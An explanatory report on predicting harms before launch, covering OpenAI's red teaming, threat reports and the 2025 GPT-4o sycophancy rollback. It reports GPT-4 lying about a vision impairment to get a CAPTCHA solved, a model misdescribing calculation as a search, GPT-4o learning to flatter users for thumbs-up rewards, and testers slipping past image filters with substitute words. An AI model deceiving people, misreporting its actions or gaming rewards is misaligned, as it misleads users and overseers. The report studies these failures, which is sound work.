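|---|---|---|
| Treating an event as certain | Number of reasons | Treating it as possible |
| Premortem on the flu plan | Confidence in the plan | Four other approaches |
| Blip | Number of consequences | Memory and online search |
| Farsight | Number of harms; rated likelihood and severity | Written guide |
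| Sticky stories | Time; number and variety of harms; signs of reflection | Ordinary stories |
| ECHO | Harms that students considered plausible | None |
| RiskLens | Relevance according to GPT-4o; users' ratings of their plans | Text similarity for relevance; none for users |

These studies give good reason to think that examples make developers list more harms, and some reason to think that examples widen the range of harms listed. But none of the studies compared people's lists with harms that later happened, so it is still unknown whether the longer lists include more real harms or mostly add false alarms.

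### How to test foresight on past launches

Researchers could find out by giving people information about old products and asking them to predict what went wrong. A fair test would need several precautions:

1. Choose the launches by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as every feature that ten companies announced in two particular years. If the sample contains only scandals, even a careless pessimist will score well.
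2. Collect only documents dated before each launch, and remove the product's name.
3. Assign teams at random to a premortem, a harm-listing tool or an ordinary discussion of the same length. Each team submits ten warnings that say who would harm whom and how, with a probability for each.
4. Have other researchers, who have not seen the warnings, record the harms that occurred in the three years after launch.
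5. Ask judges who don't know which method each team used to match the warnings with the recorded harms.
6. Have the judges also compare each team's warnings with the harms of a different product.

The sixth step identifies vague warnings. If a team's warnings match another product's harms as closely as they match those of its own product, the team has shown general pessimism but no insight into the feature. The researchers should also check whether the company changed the product before the harm could occur.

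Such a study would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a method that catches half of all harms from one that catches two thirds takes about 130 recorded harms per method. If one launch in five led to a recorded harm, that would mean 650 launches per method, or somewhat fewer if every method were applied to the same launches. The expense may explain why researchers have counted reasons instead.

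The RiskLens collection would be an easy place to start. It contains 9,688 products from before November 2024 and 1,688 incidents recorded in the twenty months after that. But most of the products come from small companies that journalists rarely write about, so few are likely to appear among the incidents.

Participants must not know how the products turned out, because Fischhoff found that people cannot simply ignore an outcome they know. Researchers could use obscure or foreign products and ask everyone at the end whether they had recognised any. They should also check whether the materials reflect later events. For instance, the harm categories in Farsight's written guide come from a taxonomy published in 2023, after many scandals that could have informed it, so a team using the guide to review a feature from 2015 would have a kind of hindsight.

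### When the language model knows the answer

Language models make the problem much worse, and Farsight, sticky stories and RiskLens all depend on them. A model's training text includes news reports of what went wrong with well-known products. If asked about the dangers of a coin-sized tag that helps people find their keys, a current model will mention stalking. Its answer doesn't show whether it inferred the risk from the description or repeated it from thousands of articles about the AirTag.

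Removing the product's name does little good when the description still identifies it. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2021 is also unreliable, because its knowledge of how people misuse tags comes partly from later events and has no dates attached. An incident database causes a similar leak if the tool can search reports from after the launch, but researchers can fix that by deleting those reports.

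One solution is to use an older model whose training text ends before the launch. This works only if the developer's stated cut-off date is accurate and later rounds of training added nothing newer. The older model is also weaker than one a company would use today, so a poor score would be limited evidence about current tools.

Researchers could also check for recall by changing the product. For example, they could describe a tag that works only within ten metres of its owner's phone, which would make it nearly useless for following a person across a city. If a model still lists that danger first, it is probably recalling the AirTag rather than reasoning from the description. A model that passes may still have some memory of the real case, so the check cannot rule out contamination.

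A model can draw on information about past scandals when it reviews a new product, and developers should use this advantage. But a model's score in a test on old products also reflects information about how those particular products turned out, which doesn't exist for an unreleased feature.

The cleanest test would therefore use features that are about to launch. Researchers would run premortems and harm-listing tools on them, store the dated lists where nobody can change them, and compare the lists with what happens over the next two or three years. Because the outcomes would not have happened yet, they could not influence the lists, whether people or models produced them. The main drawbacks are the wait and the risk that companies will have replaced both the features and the tools by the time the results are in.

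## Red teaming of OpenAI's models and the misuse that followed

Red teamers try to make a product fail, whereas people in a premortem imagine how it will fail. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had outsiders red team its major models since 2022. It has also published predictions of misuse since 2019 and, since about 2024, reports on the misuse it has caught. Comparing the predictions with the reports gives a rough version of the test that nobody has run on premortems, although OpenAI wrote both.

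### How a red-teaming campaign runs

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI's staff usually make the initial choice of which harms to look for, because they know which of the model's abilities are new and what went wrong with earlier models. Each area of testing ideally gets a hypothesis stating what the risk is, who would suffer from it and who or what would cause it. If Apple had written such a hypothesis for the AirTag, it would have had to decide whether the stalker was a stranger or a partner.

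Next, the company recruits testers to suit the product. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the risk that the model would act on its own to gain power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and bias. The company also has to choose which version to test. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by the launch. A nearly finished version shows which safeguards fail. The released version is the most realistic to test, but the public can already use it.

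The testers then probe the model, mostly by making a request, seeing how it responds and trying again in a different way. They may rephrase a forbidden request, disguise its purpose or spread it over a long conversation, and programs can generate many more variations. Testers record the exchange, the type of harm and how serious they think it is. Staff grade these findings against the company's rules. If no rule applies, staff have to write one or change what they want the model to do.

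Engineers can respond by training the model to refuse or by adding a filter, then test again. OpenAI also turns some of the testers' requests into automated tests that it can run on later versions with little effort. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write variations on the testers' requests, then checked that the system refused each forbidden one or rewrote it before making an image.

Red teaming can find faults that a premortem would probably miss. Testers of the first DALL-E system that OpenAI opened to outside red teams found a class of substitute words that got sexual images past the filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that the model sometimes answered, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's voice, a fault that would be hard to imagine in advance.

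### GPT-2 and the disinformation that did not come

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said the company would not release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

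Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that during those nine months OpenAI monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no actual misuse there. It acknowledged that it could not observe well-funded groups such as state agencies, which were also the most likely to have the means to misuse the model.

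Outside researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. At Cornell University, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so holding back the full model seemed to achieve little. OpenAI could not learn from either study how many people would bother to misuse GPT-2. When it released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

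MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers considered the delay a smart precaution and others considered it a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up.

The delay may have prevented some misuse, but probably not much, because another group had published a similar model before OpenAI released the full one. A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not good enough. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. They expected this difficulty to lead someone to build a public service that produced text on demand, which unskilled people could misuse. They called this a substantial threat but could not say when it would arrive. OpenAI launched such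 a service seven months later.

The prediction about disinformation had no deadline, so whether it counts as correct depends on when one checks. In November 2019 it looked like a false alarm. By 2026 it was clearly correct, though for models much better than GPT-2.

### GPT-3 and the cap on length

In June 2020 OpenAI launched a service that gave developers access to GPT-3, and by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse it. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the misuse often took "different forms than we feared most". OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies.

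OpenAI said that it had not anticipated some kinds of misuse, and that there were others it had anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent". It did not say which examples belonged in which group. However, Solaiman and colleagues had written in 2019 about spam and about how internet trolls got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post offensive messages on Twitter. OpenAI's own staff had therefore described both kinds of abuse in general terms before GPT-3 was available. OpenAI mainly failed on weight, the second of the four questions, and a longer list of possible harms would not have fixed that.

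The company's main worry also led it to limit the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI later tested longer outputs in a pilot study and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater danger. The cap passes the first three of the four questions but fails the last, because OpenAI had guessed wrong about how people would do the harm.

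OpenAI deserves some credit for testing the cap and publishing the result, since companies have little reason to announce that a safeguard was useless. Apple did nothing comparable with the AirTag's three-day delay.

### The twelve risks of GPT-4

A system card is a developer's public report on the risks and safety tests of an AI system. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, lists twelve risks. Seven are about the model's behaviour or its effects on society: hallucinations (confident false statements), harmful content, unfair treatment of different groups, risky emergent behaviour, economic impacts, acceleration of the race between AI developers, and overreliance. The other five are disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity and interactions with other systems.

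OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts from August 2022 onwards. They produced some fairly precise findings:

- With a human editor, GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas.
- On some questions about weapons, it saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, but its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use.
- It could write good phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, if the user already knew something about the target. It was poor at building working attacks on software.
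- When combined with outside data, it might help someone identify a private individual.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. In one task, the model needed a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and it told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment. The Center tested an earlier version of GPT-4, and the final version was better in some of the relevant respects.

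OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse many of the requests that its testers had tried. It reported that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content, but warned that people could still bypass the safeguards. OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before release, though it had tested similar versions earlier.

According to the card, most of the testers had higher degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought its recruiting probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". It had looked for specialists in fields including nuclear risk, biology, chemistry, education and law, but it did not list financial crime.

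### What the threat reports recorded

OpenAI's threat reports describe accounts it has banned and what their users were doing. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covered ten cases, including influence operations, deceptive employment schemes and a "task scam", in which victims pay to unlock earnings that do not exist. The October edition reported that criminals were mostly fitting AI into their existing ways of working, and that more of them were using several companies' models.

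Much of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is about fraud. One network, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia. It used ChatGPT to write advertisements, a chatbot to play a flirtatious receptionist, and human staff to press victims for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Another network posed as law firms and offered to recover money people had lost to scammers. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described another Cambodian operation involving romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation.

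OpenAI's models are also regularly used in influence operations. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian-run research centre in Latin America and a group of fake Iranian journalists. It rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported on a think tank whose listed researchers said they had no connection with it. The Iranian group published almost 100 articles, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

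Reports from a second developer help show whether OpenAI's cases are peculiar to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases involving cyberattacks, conventional weapons, biology and surveillance of dissidents, as well as scams and propaganda.

| Risk | Later reports of misuse | Result |
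|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Chinese, Russian and Iranian operations | Came true |
| Cybersecurity | Phishing, then help at many stages of an attack | Came true and went further than the 2023 tests found |
| Privacy | Searches for information on Americans; systems for monitoring dissidents | Came true |
| Interactions with other systems | Scammers combined chatbots, advertisements and messaging apps | Came true in a simple form |
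| Weapons | No case in OpenAI's February 2026 report; cases in Anthropic's | People tried; the harm done is unclear |
| The seven risks of behaviour and social effects | Mostly outside the scope of threat reports | Needs other evidence |
| Organised fraud | Romance, task, investment and recovery scams | Not on the list, though phishing was covered |
| Copying the model | Over 15,000 accounts in one campaign | Not on the list |

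The last row refers to distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a rival model on them. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported the number of accounts. Distillation mainly harms the developer, but the rival model may also lack the original's safeguards.

On this evidence, OpenAI identified most of the main kinds of deliberate misuse, but the comparison favors the company. "Cybersecurity" is so broad a category that some misuse was almost certain to fall under it. Most of the cases also involve later models, so they don't test whether OpenAI judged GPT-4's abilities correctly. The company can also report only the misuse it detects. If its investigators look hardest for propaganda, they will find more of it than of other misuse, which makes a prediction about propaganda look more accurate.

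Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth, appears in the card only in a footnote. It became much more important with GPT-4o, which some users came to rely on emotionally.

### Prevented harms and false alarms

Judging by OpenAI's own reports, weapons risk looks the most like a false alarm of the five risks of deliberate misuse. But the reports would look the same if GPT-4's refusals had prevented the harm.

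Developers can partly solve this problem by counting blocked attempts as well as completed harms. In the February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The request confirms that people will ask for such help. Anthropic's weapons cases likewise suggest that the warning was justified. A count of refusals for each risk would be more informative than a selection of cases, but OpenAI does not publish one.

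The refusal also shows the limits of a safeguard that covers only one product. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation used other AI models, especially Chinese ones that it ran on its own computers. OpenAI's safeguard kept its model from writing the plan but apparently did not protect the prime minister.

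### Harmless requests

Red teamers usually ask whether a model will produce something harmful, but many of the people in the threat reports asked for things that are harmless by themselves. The fake law firms used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims. The fake dating agency also used it to help with accounts and daily reports, including estimates of how much each victim could still pay. The Russian operators in Latin America mainly used it to write reports to their superior, according to Bot Mutiny.

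Some people misuse models for ordinary tasks, such as translating a friendly message or tidying up a report, but a model that refused these tasks would be useless to everyone else. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its assessment of harmful content left out the context in which people would use that content. It concentrated on content that could do harm in any context, such as instructions for planning an attack. This made the tests manageable but excluded much of what scammers later did. A company is more likely to catch scammers after release by watching for patterns across accounts, such as one user translating similar declarations of love to dozens of strangers.

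The prediction about propaganda has a similar weakness. GPT-4's testers assessed how well it could write, but operations seldom lacked good writing. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because more popular accounts had posted the successful ones. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the Russian research centre's published work came from local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Studying how earlier propagandists had worked might have revealed what operations needed better than testing the model's prose did.

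### One failure in a million conversations

Even when testers look for the right harm, they may not see it if it is rare. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in a million, and a developer tests it on 100,000 conversations typical of real use. The chance that all of them go well is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90.5%, so the developer has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure even once. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure will occur about 100 times a day.

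The developer would need about three million test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which could still mean 3,000 failures a day.

Directed probing can find a rare failure in far fewer conversations than random sampling. For example, the failure might happen only when someone asks about drug doses in the middle of a role-play. If one conversation in 10,000 is like this, and the model fails in one in 100 of those, the overall rate is the same one in a million. A tester who tries only these conversations needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, compared with about 3 million under random sampling.

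Directed probing takes fewer attempts than random sampling only if someone thinks to test that combination. The guess need not be precise, since a tester who tried many kinds of medical question in many kinds of role-play would still need far fewer attempts. But a developer cannot tell from directed probing alone whether the failure will occur once a year or 100 times a day in ordinary use.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict how likely the riskiest request in a much larger set was to succeed. A model's answers vary, so a request that it normally refuses may succeed once in a thousand attempts. They estimated this probability, *p*, for each test request and converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls almost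 linearly as the score increases. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to make the prediction.

Forecasts of misuse that used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one. However, the method assumes that users will make the same kinds of requests as the testers, so it can predict what happens when many more people ask but not a new use.

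### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has also begun testing new models on real user conversations, as it explains in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. It then counts the bad answers to predict how common they will be after release.

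Before looking at the measured rates, OpenAI fixed its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, although it had updated the method after the model's release. Developers rarely check their predictions this way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations gave the correct direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before gave the correct direction in 7 of 13, about the same as chance.

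The replays predicted exact rates less well. Across all 20 behaviours, they did no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as in the previous model. One fault, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, was 21 times more common than predicted.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, something just below that limit would happen almost 500 times a day, so the company still relies on red teaming for rare, severe harms. Old conversations also show only how people used old products. Replaying them is therefore least informative about the emergent uses that a new feature makes possible, which are the ones a review most needs to find.

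### Is it security theatre?

Some critics doubt that red teaming deserves the trust that companies and governments place in it. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed cases and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found no agreement on what the term covers. They think the method can be useful, but that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but add little protection. OpenAI also had some concerns about the term. It said in the GPT-4 card that it was working towards clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances", but it kept using "red team" for simplicity.

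*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that red teaming calms the fears of the public, governments and investors. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), outsiders have too little information to ask for better tests. A company could therefore reassure them nearly as much with a weak exercise as with a strong one.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes AI red teams for now looking mostly for technical flaws in models, and the threat reports support this criticism. Red teams began in the military to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, including while leaders were deciding whether to approve it. A team with that older role might have asked OpenAI why it expected propagandists to want long articles, or whether criminals would care more about translation than about forbidden instructions.

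Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts and recommends attacking whole products as a real adversary would, instead of testing only the model. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming is not a panacea. They want people outside the company to set the thresholds for acceptable risk and someone to be accountable for the problems testers discover.

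Red teaming at OpenAI has led to stronger image filters and protections against voice imitation. There is much less public evidence that a finding can delay or stop a launch. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how to avoid speeding up the race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would help. OpenAI published this prediction in the system card on the day it released the model.

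## The GPT-4o update that passed its deployment review

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The update had passed OpenAI's deployment review, the tests and decisions a model goes through before release. OpenAI published a detailed account of that review a week later, and journalists have since interviewed dozens of its employees, so the case shows better than most which warnings existed before a launch and how the company handled them.

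### What OpenAI knew before April 2025

OpenAI had already noticed that people could become attached to GPT-4o. The August 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* has a section on emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot at the expense of one's relationships, well-being or obligations. During early tests, some people talked to the model as though they had a bond with it, saying, for example, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks looked harmless but wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It also warned that users could become dependent on a model that remembers details about them.

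The section on emotional reliance contains no test or safeguard, only a promise from OpenAI to study the issue further. By contrast, OpenAI tested persuasion against thresholds it had set in advance, and a high enough score would have delayed the release until the company reduced the risk.

In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may talk to it more. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly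 designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

OpenAI had warnings as early as 2020, when Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was using one of its models. Some Replika users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She said this after the scandal, so hindsight could have influenced her account. But employees had argued about AI companions in memos and Slack messages at the time, so dated records probably exist.

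Sycophancy was a known problem too. A researcher described the risk in 2021, and the rival company Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI has acknowledged that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April launch.

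### The parts of the review

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks OpenAI's models went through at the time. The last column of this table is an assessment of the limits of those checks.

| Part | What OpenAI looked at | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Any behaviour for which nobody had written a test |
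| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Rare faults and effects that take weeks to develop |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help; also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Harm to a well-meaning user in an ordinary conversation |
| Frontier risk tests and red teaming | Severe risks such as bioweapons, resistance to known harms, and possible new risks | Problems in updates that did not qualify for these checks |
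| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and usage | Harm that users enjoy or do not notice |

The safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations and deception, but used those results mainly to track its progress. It reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new product features. The April update probably did not qualify for red teaming, because it revised a model almost a year old and OpenAI expected it to be "fairly subtle".

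The A/B test gave some users the new version and others the old, and compared their behaviour. It was the only part of the review that showed how the public would react, but it recorded those reactions as clicks and visits. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, and only find out months later that the plan was bad.

Averages also hide harm to small groups. Suppose 70 of the 100,000 people in a trial showed signs of psychosis or mania, about the share OpenAI later estimated among its users. Even if the new model made all 70 worse, the average rating would hardly change, and some of the 70 might rate the model highly.

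### How the changes combined

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. When different answers score best on different signals, the signals' relative weights determine which answer scores highest overall.

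The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Engineers had tested many such changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals, but an invented example shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering reply. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.50. Change A gives 30% of the total weight to thumbs-up data, which scores the candid reply 0.50 and the flattering one 0.90. Change B, perhaps a new batch of training data, makes the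 main signal worse at detecting flattery, which raises the flattering reply's score on that signal to 0.70.

| Version | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Change A only | 0.71 | 0.62 | Candid |
| Change B only | 0.80 | 0.70 | Candid |
| Both changes | 0.71 | 0.76 | Flattering |

Engineers who tested A and B separately would find that the candid reply still won. A test of the combined model would reveal the problem only if it included questions like this one.

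Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit it. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answer. Thumbs-up data always has this problem, because users are rating replies to their own prompts. A stranger rating the reply to someone else's business plan has much less reason to enjoy the flattery.

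The other possible causes are less certain. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update had also launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated blamed the weight given to conversations that users had liked. OpenAI gave a similar account in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it admitted focusing "too much on short-term feedback". The thumbs-up reward is therefore the best-supported cause, though nobody outside the company has been able to test it.

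Training the model on thumbs-up clicks also weakened the review, because a model that has learned to earn those clicks will tend to do well in an A/B test that counts them.

### From launch to rollback

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".
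- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of complaints and monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system message to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** It published its first explanation, followed by the longer one on 2 May.

Some of the replies that users shared were silly. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Others were more worrying. Georgetown Law cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth. Users' posts may leave out earlier messages that influenced such replies, but OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage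 impulsive actions.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained right away because the flattery was common, not a one-in-a-million failure. Testers would probably have found it by counting flattering replies in a few hundred ordinary conversations.

The rollback restored a version that was also too sycophantic. OpenAI internally called the April update HH and the version it replaced, from late March, GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. So GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

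### The decision to launch

OpenAI says that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. However, some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The review included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no score to check their impressions against. It had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone, and it chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

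The testers' warning sounds more specific in the later press account. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

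These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. The employees spoke months after the scandal, when they could easily have remembered "slightly off" as "sycophantic." OpenAI wrote within a week of the rollback, but it had a reason to make the warning sound vague, because ignoring a vague warning is more excusable. The dates and wording of the Slack messages would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them. It also has not said who approved the launch, which Georgetown Law lists among the open questions.

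Four employees told the Times that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to HH each day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. OpenAI says it looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and the return rate alone doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

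Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees, because the people he talked to who train model behaviour at several companies were not thinking about user retention at all. This is compatible with the Times account, since the people who trained HH may never have thought about retention, even though those who chose it from several candidates saw that it brought users back.

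In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right about this launch but is less clear as a general rule. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and has not said how often its testers thought a version felt off. Their unease about HH should have worried the company a great deal if HH was the only version they said this about, but it carried little information if they said it about every version.

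OpenAI could also have delayed the update briefly rather than indefinitely, and asked the testers to spend a few days finding out what was bothering them. They could have shown the old and updated versions the same hundred weak plans, false beliefs and angry messages, and counted how often each version approved. The update did not fix an urgent problem, so a week's delay would have done little harm.

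### A failure to foresee, to measure or to heed?

OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy in general, since it had written a rule against it. But it had not fully appreciated how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it said had been less common even a year earlier. That explains why it underestimated the harm, though Replika's users had shown in 2020 how personal such conversations could become. OpenAI also didn't predict that these particular changes would interact, but deployment reviews exist partly because engineers can't predict such interactions.

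The main failure was in measurement. The simplest kind of sycophancy test asks a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's own mistaken opinion added, and counts how often the answer changes. Public sets of such questions already existed, and OpenAI had been working on its own unfinished tests. A factual test might still have missed much of what HH did, because validating someone's anger involves no factual error. OpenAI would also have needed to test HH in longer conversations with angry, anxious or overconfident users.

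OpenAI also failed to heed a warning, but the lack of a sycophancy test made that mistake much more likely. Lambert thinks AI researchers tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. If there had been a sycophancy score, the testers could have pointed to it.

Georgetown Law suggests a broader cause. It notes that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers and, according to the Financial Times, had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing that April. These changes may have delayed the sycophancy test, but Georgetown Law gives no evidence that they did. More time for the existing tests would have made little difference, since none of them measured sycophancy.

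OpenAI passes the first of the four questions because it had described the harm before launch. It gave the harm some weight in the Model Spec but very little in the launch decision. The warning did not change the update, so the fourth question does not apply.

### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager. He began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

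These cases are better evidence about ChatGPT in general, including GG, than about HH, and it would be a mistake to blame them on the April update. HH was available to everyone for only about four days, and Raine's conversations about suicide began weeks before its release. People who talked to ChatGPT for months must have been using other versions most of the time.

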